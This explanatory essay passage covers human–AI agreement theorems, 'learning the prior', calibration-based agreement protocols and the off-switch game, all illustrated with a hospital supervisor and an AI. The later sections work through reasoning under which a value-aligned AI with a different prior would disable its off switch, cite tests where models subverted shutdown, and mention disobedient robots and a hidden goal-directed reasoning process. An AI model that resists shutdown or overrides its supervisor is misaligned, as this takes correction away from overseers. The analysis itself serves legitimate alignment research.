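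In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a related news item from around the same time. They recorded models' forecasts with and without the news, then compared the difference with the change in the average human forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' forecasts often moved in the right direction but not far enough. This is weak evidence of faulty updating, partly because the human forecasters could have seen other news since the question opened, while the models saw only one item. The size of a shift also depends on the prior. The same failed test moves the supervisor by 40 percentage points and the AI by 7, although both follow Bayes' rule. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading systems, which are larger.

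### A different prior, different information or faulty updating?

Suppose we know only that the hospital AI puts the probability of harm at 8.3% after a failed test, while the supervisor puts it at 50%. The AI may have started at 1%. It may also have started at her 10% and updated badly. Economists describe such errors with a rule that Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use to make models imitate different kinds of people:

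posterior odds = (prior odds)<sup>α</sup> × (likelihood ratio)<sup>β</sup>

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. An AI that starts at 10% but has an α of about 2.1 also ends up at 8.3%. If it sees two failed tests at once, it reaches 45%, the same as the AI that started at 1%. No number of such test results, shown together, would distinguish the two AIs. Telling them apart requires asking what the AI believed before the tests, or changing its starting point and seeing how its answers respond. When Cheng and colleagues gave models evidence from historical criminal trials and no rule to follow, large models' beliefs about guilt correlated moderately with a Bayesian calculation, and small models' beliefs correlated less.

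Asking a model for its prior helps only if the model acts on the probability it reports. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the reported probability reflected all the model's information about the diagnosis, adding the decision would not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. Adding it did improve them, so the reported probabilities left out some of the models' information, but the difference was small for the strongest models.

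You also can't tell from a model's probability how much evidence it would take to change it. A person who has seen one head in two coin tosses and a person who has seen 20 in 40 may both put the chance of heads at 50%. If the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, the first should move to 70% and the second only to 57%, assuming both began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to measure how much weight nine models gave to earlier evidence. Sixty-four earlier tosses should count as 64, but depending on the model, they counted as 20 to 53 when shown as a list and 9 to 151 when shown as totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Written reasoning largely fixed the problem. After models wrote out the counts, the same tosses counted as 58 to 67 in either format. Without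 that step, the same evidence in two formats led to different beliefs later, so no single prior could describe the model's behaviour.

Two people who share a prior and see the same facts can still disagree if they interpret the choice of facts differently. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that picks out a few features of a case for a person to look at. A person who considers why the algorithm picked those features can reach a different posterior from one who doesn't.

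None of these tests can distinguish a different prior from different information in the training data, which counts as evidence under Aumann's broad definition of information. The difference matters if the AI can share what it learned. If it could tell the supervisor about thousands of harmless changes at similar hospitals, she might revise her estimate, but the evidence may be spread across more text than she could read.

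### The prior of a neural network

In *Learning the prior*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) asked whether people would endorse a model's prior. Modern AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights until the network fits its training examples. Many settings fit equally well, and the details of the training method determine which one the developers get. In effect, the method has a prior, but nobody selected that prior for its plausibility.

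Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, illustrates the problem with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in the training photos is standing on snow. One rule identifies huskies as large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, and another identifies them by white pixels in the lower half of the picture. Both rules fit the photos perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the prior. People would reject the second rule, but a network might learn it and then mislabel huskies on grass.

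Christiano considers this a safety problem as well as a source of mistakes. If the training method has a poor prior, the network that predicts best may contain a reasoning process with a better prior. That process might have goals, and might predict accurately only while people can check its predictions.

### Getting the prior from people

Christiano's remedy is to have people supply the prior. Barnes calls it imitative generalization, because the network imitates the way people generalize. For the dog photos, it works like this:

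1. Someone proposes a text, Z, containing background assumptions, such as a guide to recognizing each breed.
2. People judge how plausible Z is before considering the labelled photos. This gives Prior(Z).
3. People look at individual photos and judge how likely each label would be if Z were true. A model, *f*, learns to predict these judgments so that people don't have to look at every photo.
4. A search finds the text with the highest score, called Z\*. The score is log Prior(Z) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, Z), where *x* is a training photo, *y* is its label, and the sum covers all the training photos.
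5. People use Z\* to label a random sample of the new photos, and a model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The score adds the logarithms of a prior and a likelihood, which is equivalent to multiplying the two, as Bayes' rule does. The two husky rules have the same likelihood, so the one that people find more plausible scores higher. A single training photo of a husky on grass would also lower the snow rule's score. Z can also include uncertainty, such as a range for some quantity. Barnes shows that the result then matches a full Bayesian update, given a suitable version of the prior term.

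The networks in this scheme only have to imitate people on questions from the same pool as their training examples. People's beliefs, not the network's prior, determine how the lessons from the old photos apply to the new ones.

### Difficulties with the method

Barnes describes the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. One problem is the search, because developers can improve a network's weights by calculating many small adjustments but have no similar way to improve a text. Christiano suggests having people propose and revise texts and training a model to imitate them.

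Z may also have to be enormous, because to compete with an ordinary network it must contain everything useful that the network would have learned. Christiano suggested letting people consult Z with AI help, for example by having two models debate a question and quote the relevant passages. Another model could generate parts of Z as needed, so nobody has to write it all down. In a later comment on his post, Christiano was less optimistic about compressing a very large Z in this way. He expected Z to be about as large as the network's weights and to look much like them, and wondered whether the method was "maybe in some sense just a reframing of the original problem".

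Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words, such as how to recognize a face or predict how a protein folds. Barnes considers making Z a neural network with notes on what each part does, such as "this neuron detects dogs' ears". People would then judge whether the notes were plausible given how the parts connect. If a neuron labeled as a husky detector responded to snow and ignored ears and fur, they would give that note a low prior. This works only if people understand the network well enough to notice.

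The method doesn't rule out rare disasters either. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, imagined a model that trains on *N* human answers and then answers 10*N* more questions, with a 1 in 10*N* chance of a catastrophic answer each time. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method ensures only good average quality, and that preventing rare failures needs something else. Later work includes *Notes on Learning the Prior*, which reconstructs Christiano's argument to explain problems that Irving raised in a 2022 post, *Learning the smooth prior*.

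If the method worked, the AI's beliefs would differ from those of the people who supplied the judgments only because of what it had learned from the data, as the common prior assumption requires. The hospital supervisor might not be one of those people, so her prior could still differ from theirs. But when she and the AI disagreed, it could show her the relevant parts of Z\*, and she could judge whether they were plausible.

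## Can a human and an AI reach agreement by exchanging opinions?

An AI that cannot show the hospital supervisor the evidence behind its estimate can still tell her the estimate, and she can reply with hers. Several theorems show that two people who keep exchanging estimates, and who update correctly on each other's answers, end up with nearly the same number. The classic proofs assume that both sides share a prior and report their estimates honestly, which an AI with aims of its own might not do.

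### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) extends this result to any number of people and points out that it holds however different their observations and experiences.

Call the event *H*, for harm, the supervisor's probability *a* and the AI's probability *b*. The proof takes five steps.

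1. Let *C* be the smallest event that is common knowledge, which consists of all the states we can reach from the true one through states that the supervisor or the AI cannot tell apart. If *C* contains one state from a cell, it contains the whole cell. So *C* consists of complete cells of her partition, and also of complete cells of the AI's.
2. The supervisor's probability is *a* in every one of her cells in *C*. If it were different in any of them, *a* would not be common knowledge.
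3. In each of those cells, *p*(*H* and the cell) = *a* × *p*(the cell). Adding up the cells gives *p*(*H* and *C*) = *a* × *p*(*C*), so *a* = *p*(*H* | *C*).
4. The same reasoning with the AI's cells gives *b* = *p*(*H* | *C*).
5. Therefore *a* = *b*.

If the supervisor has prior *p<sub>S</sub>* and the AI has prior *p<sub>A</sub>*, steps 3 and 4 still hold and give *a* = *p<sub>S</sub>*(*H* | *C*) and *b* = *p<sub>A</sub>*(*H* | *C*). Step 5 no longer follows, because it requires a common prior. Once both probabilities are common knowledge, any gap between them comes entirely from what the two priors imply about *H* given *C*, not from private information.

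Step 5 requires only that the priors give *H* the same probability given *C*, so they can differ elsewhere. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) derives an agreement theorem from a framework by Alfréd Rényi that starts from conditional probabilities instead of a single prior. This relaxes the assumption that the priors match, but it doesn't help a supervisor and an AI who disagree about harm itself.

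### Reaching agreement by talking

Aumann's theorem describes people whose probabilities are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two people can make their probabilities common knowledge by taking turns announcing them, with each person updating on what the other has said.

In Aumann's four-state example, the event occurs in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1. The first person can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second can tell whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}.

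- The first person says 1/2. The answer would have been 1/2 in any state, so the second person learns nothing.
- The second person says 1/3. In state 4 the answer would have been 1, so the first person can rule out state 4.
- The first person says 1/2 again. In state 3 the answer would now have been 0, so the second person can rule out state 3.
- The second person now says 1/2, and they agree.

The first person gave the same answer twice, but only the second one was informative.

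If there are finitely many states, the conversation must end in agreement, because each informative announcement splits a cell and this can happen only finitely many times. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also found cases where agreement takes many steps. With infinitely many states, it can take even longer. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (2021) gives an example in which people reach a consensus only after two infinite series of messages and then two more.

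A human and an AI can also agree on a poor estimate. Suppose a software change is harmful if it was written for a different version of a hospital's network from the one installed. There are two possible versions. The AI knows which one the change was written for, and the human supervisor knows which one is installed. Each considers both possibilities equally likely for the version they don't know, so both put the chance of harm at 50% and keep repeating that estimate. They agree, although together they have enough information to know whether the change is harmful.

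*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives a condition that rules this out. Roughly, each person's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's. When this holds, two people who agree are also close to the truth, however little they have told each other. The version example fails this condition because each piece of information is worthless without the other.

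### How many messages does it take?

In a large model, a finite number of messages could still be more than anyone could send. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved that if two people share a prior, about 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states. With ε and δ both at 0.1, it is about 1,000 messages, ignoring constant factors.

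We can see where the formula comes from by following the squared error of the latest announcement, which is the square of its distance from the true value. Suppose the AI announces *x*, and the supervisor uses it, along with everything else she knows, to work out a new estimate *y*. Since *y* is her best estimate given information that includes *x*,

expected error of *x* − expected error of *y* = expected value of (*x* − *y*)²

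So each announcement reduces the expected error by the expected square of the gap. If the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the reduction is at least δε². The expected error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) reductions of that size. After at most that many, an announcement must come within ε of the previous one with probability above 1 − δ.

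The reduction on the supervisor's turn is an expectation under her prior, and the reduction on the AI's turn is an expectation under the AI's prior. We can subtract both from the same total only if the supervisor and the AI have a common prior.

### What happens when the priors differ

Suppose there are two states, and neither player has any private information. The supervisor gives the first state a probability of 0.9, and the AI gives it 0.1. When they tell each other these probabilities, neither learns anything about which state is true, because each would have said the same number in either state. The gap between them therefore stays at 0.8 however long they continue.

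Suppose the true value is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. Under the supervisor's prior, her announcement has an expected squared error of 0.09 and the AI's has an expected squared error of 0.73. She therefore expects the error to rise by 0.64 each time the AI speaks and fall by 0.64 each time she does. The AI expects the reverse. Each expects their own announcement to improve on the last one, but the conversation makes no progress.

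Players with different priors can still pass on information. In the hospital case, suppose only the AI has seen the test result. If the supervisor knows that the AI started at 1%, she can infer from its answer of 8.3% that the change failed the test, and she raises her own estimate to 50%. She then knows everything the AI knew, but they still disagree.

Being wrong about the AI's prior is more dangerous. Suppose she thinks the AI started at 10%, as she did, and she doesn't know which tests it has run. An answer of 8.3% then looks like mildly good news. She lowers her estimate and approves the change, although she would have blocked it if she had seen the result herself.

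*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies a related assumption that Aumann left unstated. His proof requires the two people to share a prior and to have common knowledge both of what that prior is and that each of them updates it by conditioning on what they learn. So a supervisor and an AI that happened to start from the same prior could still misread each other if they didn't know they shared it.

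### Nayebi's theorem without a common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, aims to prove an agreement theorem without assuming a common prior. The paper is a later version of the one that called this a very strong assumption for alignment.

The model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* tasks. Each task has at most *D* possible states and an objective, which gives every state a value between 0 and 1. For the hospital, one objective might be whether a change is harmful and another whether it exposes patients' records. Each agent has its own prior for each task and knows the other agents' partitions. The agents announce their expected values and refine their partitions in response, until any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε on every task with high probability. Nayebi calls this ⟨*M*, *N*, ε, δ⟩-agreement.

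Nayebi measures how far apart two priors are with a quantity called prior distance, which comes from Hellman:

ν = the smallest possible value of ‖*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*‖ + ‖*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*‖

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two priors, *p* is any distribution that both could be moved to, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute differences over all states. The result is the total difference between the priors. It is 0 if they are the same, 0.18 for the hospital supervisor and the AI, and 1.6 in the example with priors of 0.9 and 0.1.

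The main theorem gives an upper bound on the number of messages that the agents need:

O(*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²))

The O means that the true number is at most a fixed multiple of this expression. The first term covers the messages that bring the agents to a common prior, and the second covers the exchange after that, which is like Aaronson's. With one task, two agents, four states, and ε and δ both at 0.1, the terms are 16 and 1.28 million. The second is much larger than Aaronson's 1,000 because it allows for many agents who may be able to talk only to their neighbours in a ring. Nayebi shows that the bound stays the same if the agents can announce only "high", "medium" or "low".

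For some tasks and priors, any method of communication needs Ω(*MN*² log(1/ε)) bits, where Ω means "at least a fixed multiple of". This lower bound grows with the number of tasks, the number of pairs of agents, and the precision they want. Nayebi concludes that aligning an AI with every human value would take too much communication, and that developers should choose a small set of values instead. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a forum summary, Nayebi adds that the number of values matters more in practice than the number of agents, since AIs need to agree with us but not necessarily with each other.

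A second lower bound on communication, Ω(*MN*²[*D*ν + log(1/ε)]), does increase with the distance between the priors, and also with the number of states. It applies to conversations in which the agents first construct a common prior and then use it, and in which each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor.

All of these figures are for agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi also considers agents that must estimate one another's expectations by sampling. The upper bound for these agents is exponential in the number of states. Even with two agents, a common prior, one task, and very loose requirements (ε = δ = 1/2), making the agents hard to distinguish from ideal Bayesians could take more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Sampling works especially poorly for rare events. If two priors differ only slightly, by ν, the agents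 may need about 1/ν samples before they can send the first message.

Nayebi compares this framework with seven others. Two, debate and iterated amplification, are proposals for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model, and a new model learns from the answers. The comparison also includes Hellman's work on priors that are almost common, and *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, which replaces the prior with a condition on the players' track records.

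| Framework | Assumes a common prior? | Allows approximate agreement? | Allows limited computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's theorem | Yes | No | No |
| Aaronson's bound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Almost common priors | No | No | No |
| Debate | No | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tractable agreement protocols | No | Yes | Yes |
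| Nayebi's framework | No | Yes | Yes |

A framework with a "no" in the first column may still be unable to cope with some differences in beliefs. Debate, for example, doesn't need a common prior, but Nayebi notes that it relies on a correct and unbiased human judge. If the supervisor were the judge and her 10% were badly wrong, debate would have a problem too.

### Does disagreement always lead to learning?

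Nayebi's upper bound depends on two lemmas. The first is that, as long as some agents disagree, at least one of them will refine its partition within O(*N*) messages. The second is that the agents will have a common prior after O(*N*²*D*) messages on each task.

If the agents share a prior, the first lemma follows from Aumann's theorem. Suppose that no announcement could teach anyone anything. Then everyone's estimates would already be common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they would be equal. So if the estimates differ, some announcement would teach someone something. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* proves a similar lemma for like-minded people, meaning those who would send the same message if they had the same information.

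Nayebi also argues that disagreement leads to a "surprising" message, which refines somebody's partition, but this does not follow without a common prior. The example with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 is a counterexample, because the players disagree by 0.8 and yet each can predict exactly what the other will say. If they didn't know each other's priors, the first announcement might surprise them, but they would learn about the speaker from it, not about the state. Nayebi's algorithm checks after each round of messages whether a common prior fits the agents' beliefs and starts another round if none does, so in this example it would run forever.

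The second lemma is better supported if we read it as a claim about sufficiently fine partitions. Nayebi proves it by counting cells, using Hellman and Samet's result that, for some partitions, any beliefs fit a common prior. For a supervisor and an AI, we can draw a dot for each cell in either partition and, for each state, a line joining the supervisor's cell that contains it to the AI's cell that contains it. If the lines form no loops, a common prior exists whatever the two believe within their cells.

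In the two-state example, each player has one cell, so the graph has two dots joined by two lines, which form a loop. If the AI learned which state was true, it would have two cells and there would be no loop. The supervisor's prior of 0.9 and 0.1 would then be a common prior. It would fit the AI too, because the AI would be certain of the true state whatever prior it started from.

The drawing also shows how much the players must learn before they can be sure of a common prior. If neither player can tell two states apart, the lines for those states join the same pair of dots and form a loop. The supervisor and the AI are therefore guaranteed a common prior, whatever their beliefs, only if their combined information identifies the true state. Less information may be enough if we know their priors, but it must at least distinguish any two states whose relative odds they disagreed about at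 the start. After the failed test in the hospital, "harmful" and "safe" are two such states. Neither player can tell which is true, so no exchange of opinions will give them a common prior.

Nayebi proves the lower bound containing *D*ν for partitions that have no loops of this kind. For these partitions, Hellman and Samet's result already guarantees a common prior for the players' current beliefs, and with a common prior, Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on the number of states. The extra term therefore comes from one way of constructing a prior, and other ways of reaching agreement may avoid it.

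### Learning the state or adopting a prior

In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi described the algorithm as having two stages. The agents first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior, then condition on that prior until they agree. Whether the agreement is genuine depends on how they complete the first stage.

Evidence from outside the conversation might refine their partitions. For example, the supervisor and the AI could run more tests until one of them knew whether the change was harmful. Conditioning on the constructed prior would then change nobody's mind, because that prior fits what each already believes. But this would be due mostly to the tests, and the theorem doesn't establish how many they would need or whether good enough tests exist.

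Even then, the meaning of the guarantee depends on the constructed prior, which determines the probability of agreement. Suppose the AI knows whether the change is harmful and the supervisor still puts the probability of harm at 10%. The only common prior that fits is the supervisor's. If their conversation failed to reach agreement only when a change was harmful, it would fail 10% of the time under that prior but 1% of the time under the AI's original one. A guarantee of agreement with 95% probability would therefore hold under the AI's original prior but not under the common one.

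The players could instead adopt a compromise without waiting for evidence. This is quick, but Bayes' rule doesn't justify it for either player. Prior distance doesn't determine which compromise to choose, either, because with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, every compromise between the two gives the same total distance of 1.6. In the hospital case, any compromise above 20% after the failed test means blocking the change and any below 20% means approving it, so an AI that could choose the compromise could choose the decision.

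This weakens the upper bound but not the general lower bound, since a conversation that never ends uses more than the minimum number of bits. In the forum summary, Nayebi describes the upper bound mainly as a certificate that agreement is not impossibly hard. For players with different priors, it shows this only if they keep getting evidence from outside the conversation.

### Calibration in place of a prior

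Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth avoid the problem by not using a prior. They consider a human and an AI who make predictions about a long series of cases and find out afterwards what happened. In each case, the AI makes a prediction, the human replies, and they continue until they agree closely enough. Each must be calibrated in a way that takes account of what the other has just said, but neither has to be Bayesian.

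For example, among the software changes for which the AI said 10% and the supervisor then replied 30%, about 30% must turn out to be harmful. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. If 10% of all changes are harmful, an AI that always says 10% is calibrated in the ordinary sense, even if it ignores the supervisor.

Suppose the AI said 10% in 100 cases, and 30 of the changes turned out to be harmful. The AI's squared errors add up to 30 × 0.81 + 70 × 0.01 = 25. If the supervisor replied 30% each time, hers add up to 30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09 = 21. The reduction of 4 equals 100 × 0.2², where 0.2 is the gap between their estimates. If she had replied 50% each time, she would not have been calibrated, and her total would have been 25, the same as the AI's.

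This is the same equation as in the argument for Aaronson's bound, but with averages over actual cases instead of expectations under a prior. Each calibrated reply reduces the total error by the square of the gap. Both players' predictions are now scored against the same outcomes, so all the reductions come off one total. Disagreements larger than ε can therefore persist in more than a share δ of the cases for at most about 1/(δε²) rounds, apart from an allowance for imperfect calibration. Collina and colleagues thus recover Aaronson's result under weaker assumptions.

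The two players with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 could not both meet this condition. If the first state occurs in 60% of cases, a calibrated player with no private information must say 0.6. Two players who meet the condition agree because both have learned the true frequency.

The method also works when the human doesn't state probabilities. The supervisor could just say whether she would approve or block the change, and the AI would revise its prediction in response. The number of rounds doesn't depend on how many outcomes are possible.

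A 2025 sequel, *Collaborative Prediction*, by the same four researchers with Ira Globus-Harris and Mirah Shi, examines how accurate the agreed predictions are. The human and the AI see different facts about each case and exchange only their predictions. They can still predict nearly as well as the best rule, from a chosen class, that uses both sets of facts. This requires that whenever a rule using both sets of facts would beat a constant guess, a rule using only one set would too. Rules that add up the effects of separate facts can satisfy this condition. The example with the two software versions does not, because knowing one version doesn't help without knowing the other.

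### What data does calibration need?

Without a prior, the players need a record of similar cases with known outcomes. If the supervisor and the AI each round their predictions to one of ten values, there are 100 combinations of a prediction and a reply. Estimating a frequency near 50% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 100 cases, so covering every combination would take about 10,000 cases, even if they were spread evenly. A hospital that made 500 such changes a year would need 20 years to collect that many for a single round of conversation, and each further round has its own replies to check. Coarser predictions would need less data but would also allow larger disagreements.

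The AI can meet the condition by using an algorithm that corrects its predictions as outcomes come in. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any machine learning algorithm into one that does this. The supervisor has to meet the condition through experience or let software adjust her answers to fit her record.

The players also have to see the outcomes. If the supervisor blocks a change, she may never find out whether it would have caused harm, so the record will lack the cases she was most worried about. She could run blocked changes on a copy of the network, but then the players would be calibrated to what happens on the copy rather than on the network itself.

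A disagreement like the one between the supervisor's 10% and the AI's 1% takes little data to settle. After 100 changes, she would expect about ten to be harmful and the AI would expect about one, so they could usually tell from the record which of them was closer. Two players who put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would need several thousand cases. Because calibration is an average, an AI could be wrong about one disastrous change among those thousands and still have an almost perfect record.

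## Will an AI defer to a human it thinks is wrong about the facts?

If the hospital supervisor and the AI exchange estimates and still disagree, one of them has to give way. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. According to one well-known argument, an AI could be corrigible without being told to obey, as long as it wants what the human wants and is unsure what that is. The argument works when the AI's doubts are about the supervisor's preferences and she knows them, but it can fail when she and the AI disagree about the facts.

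### Assistance games

The argument uses a type of model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and that other researchers now call an assistance game. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter, θ. Only the human can see θ, so the robot must learn about it from her actions. They share a prior, P₀, over θ and the starting state.

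In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip to the human and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human acted as though she were alone, she would make two paperclips. The robot would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Making one of each reduces the value of her own items by 0.04 but increases the value of the robot's by 3.2.

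### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this model to shutdown. The AI can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The action is worth *U* to her, and switching the AI off is worth 0. Only she knows *U*.

A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)] to the AI, while acting is worth E[*U*] and switching itself off is worth 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better than both if the AI thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

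Suppose the hospital AI wants to move patient records to a new system. The move is worth +10 if the new system suits the supervisor's needs and −10 if it doesn't, and she knows which. If the AI gives +10 a probability of 0.9, it expects 8 from acting and 9 from waiting.

This result does not require a common prior. The supervisor knows *U*, so she doesn't use a prior. The AI's prior affects how much it gains by waiting, but no prior makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the AI's belief equal to the distribution that generates *U*, but their proof would work for any belief.

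The result has other conditions, including that the AI has no other way to learn about *U*. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the original paper's warning that an AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

### Deferring to someone with a different prior

Now suppose that the supervisor definitely wants the new system, but the move might destroy records. She no longer knows *U*, so she has to estimate it from her prior and her information, *I*. Assume that *I* includes everything the AI knows.

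If they share a prior, she allows the move when E[*U* | *I*] is positive, and deferring is worth

E[max(E[*U* | *I*], 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The inequality holds because the inner maximum is never less than E[*U* | *I*] or 0, and the average of E[*U* | *I*] over everything the human might know is E[*U*]. So the AI should defer to a better-informed human even if she is unsure.

If their priors differ, each expectation needs a label: *S* for the supervisor and *A* for the AI. She allows the move when E*<sub>S</sub>*[*U* | *I*] is positive, but the AI values the result by E*<sub>A</sub>*[*U* | *I*]. The maximum disappears, because one player's expectation determines the decision and the other's determines its value. For the AI, deferring is now worth

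E*<sub>A</sub>*[max(E*<sub>A</sub>*[*U* | *I*], 0)] − E*<sub>A</sub>*[*D*]

where *D* is the size of E*<sub>A</sub>*[*U* | *I*] in cases where the two would decide differently, and 0 elsewhere. The first part is what deferring would be worth if she had the AI's prior. The second is what the AI expects to lose because she doesn't. The AI will defer only if her information is worth at least as much to it as their disagreement costs.

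Suppose the supervisor gives the move a 0.3 chance of success, the AI gives it 0.9, and neither has any private information. She expects the move to lose her 4, so she would stop it. The AI expects 8 from acting and 0 from deferring. Although it shares her values completely, it has a reason to disable the off switch, because it expects her to be better off that way. Disabling the switch lowers her expected payoff by 4 under her prior, but it raises her average payoff if more than half of such moves actually succeed.

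*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) cites tests in which models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. These results are weak evidence that disagreement about the facts leads AIs to resist shutdown, since a model that pursued only its task would do the same.

### How much doubt would restore deference?

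The AI might think the supervisor knows something it doesn't. Let *c* be the probability it assigns to her having learned for certain whether the move will work. If she has, she will allow the move only if it will work. Otherwise, she will rely on her prior of 0.3 and stop it. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 10 × *c*, or 9*c*, which is at least 8 only if *c* is at least 8/9, or about 89%. If they shared a prior of 0.9, any chance that she knew would be enough to justify deferring, because she would allow the move if she had learned nothing.

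The same threshold determines whether the AI waits for her order and whether it obeys a refusal, because waiting and acting lead to different outcomes only when she says no.

Imperfect evidence may not be enough to make the AI defer. Suppose the AI knows the human has run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. She would allow the move only after a pass, and the AI would value deferring at 7, still less than 8. The AI would defer only if the test were right at least 90% of the time.

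The AI might instead suspect that her prior is better than its own. If it gives a probability of *w* to 0.3 being the right figure, its overall probability of success is 0.9 − 0.6*w*. This falls to 0.5 when *w* is two thirds, at which point the AI has nothing to gain by acting and no longer thinks she is wrong to stop the move. Hanson's argument about the origins of priors is a reason for the AI to take her figure seriously, but it doesn't determine what *w* should be.

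The table shows how both thresholds depend on the AI's confidence, with the supervisor's prior fixed at 0.3.

| AI's probability that the move will succeed | Needed probability that she knows the outcome | Needed probability that her prior is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 75% | 67% | 56% |
| 90% | 89% | 67% |
| 99% | 99% | 71% |

The AI would also defer if it wrongly believed that the supervisor shared its prior. It would reason that someone who started at 90% and now wants to stop the move must have seen strong evidence against it, so its own estimate should fall to 50% or below. Deference thus depends on what the AI believes about her prior. A designer couldn't rely on the mistaken belief for long, because an AI that kept seeing moves succeed after she had tried to stop them might work out that her prior was lower.

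### When the human makes mistakes

Most later work on the off-switch game keeps a single prior and changes how rational the human is. The original paper already considers a human who sometimes presses the wrong button, especially when little is at stake. If the AI's belief about *U* is a normal distribution, its incentive to wait is the variance of that belief times how strongly her choice responds to *U*, minus the absolute value of the mean times the chance that she overrules the AI. An AI that is confident and expects her to make many errors will not wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

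*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended this to any belief about *U* and any pattern of human errors. In its model, the human makes the right choice with probability *p*, which may depend on whether the action is good or bad. If *p* is the same in both cases, our AI values waiting at 9*p* − (1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 1. It will wait if *p* is at least 0.9, so the human must be at least as reliable as the AI believes itself to be.

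This model varies the supervisor's rationality, but it can also represent a different prior. A supervisor who always stops the move is right whenever it would fail and wrong whenever it would succeed. Waiting is then worth 0, as before. For the AI, a careful supervisor whose prior leads her to always stop the move is equivalent to a careless one who always presses the off switch. Making her more rational would not help, because her reasoning is already sound.

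In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and can ignore it. The human knows her own preferences but makes mistakes, and the robot estimates her preferences from her past orders. They proved that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve her preferences better than one that always obeys.

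They also varied the robot's model of the human. A robot that didn't know about some of the features she cared about disobeyed too often. A robot that considered irrelevant features in addition to the ones she cared about was more obedient, and still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot that uses no prior and picks the preferences that best explain her orders will follow her first order whenever any other preference-inferring robot would. Robots that use a prior may refuse that order, because some priors make it look like a mistake.

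*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lets the human send information before the AI decides. In its example, she compares pairs of risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the AI learns her taste from her answers. She may choose wrongly when two recipes are similar. As in the original game, the AI has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it remains uncertain about her taste. The paper varies how rational the human is, and assumes that the AI's prior and the amount of noise in her choices are common knowledge.

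### When each side knows something different

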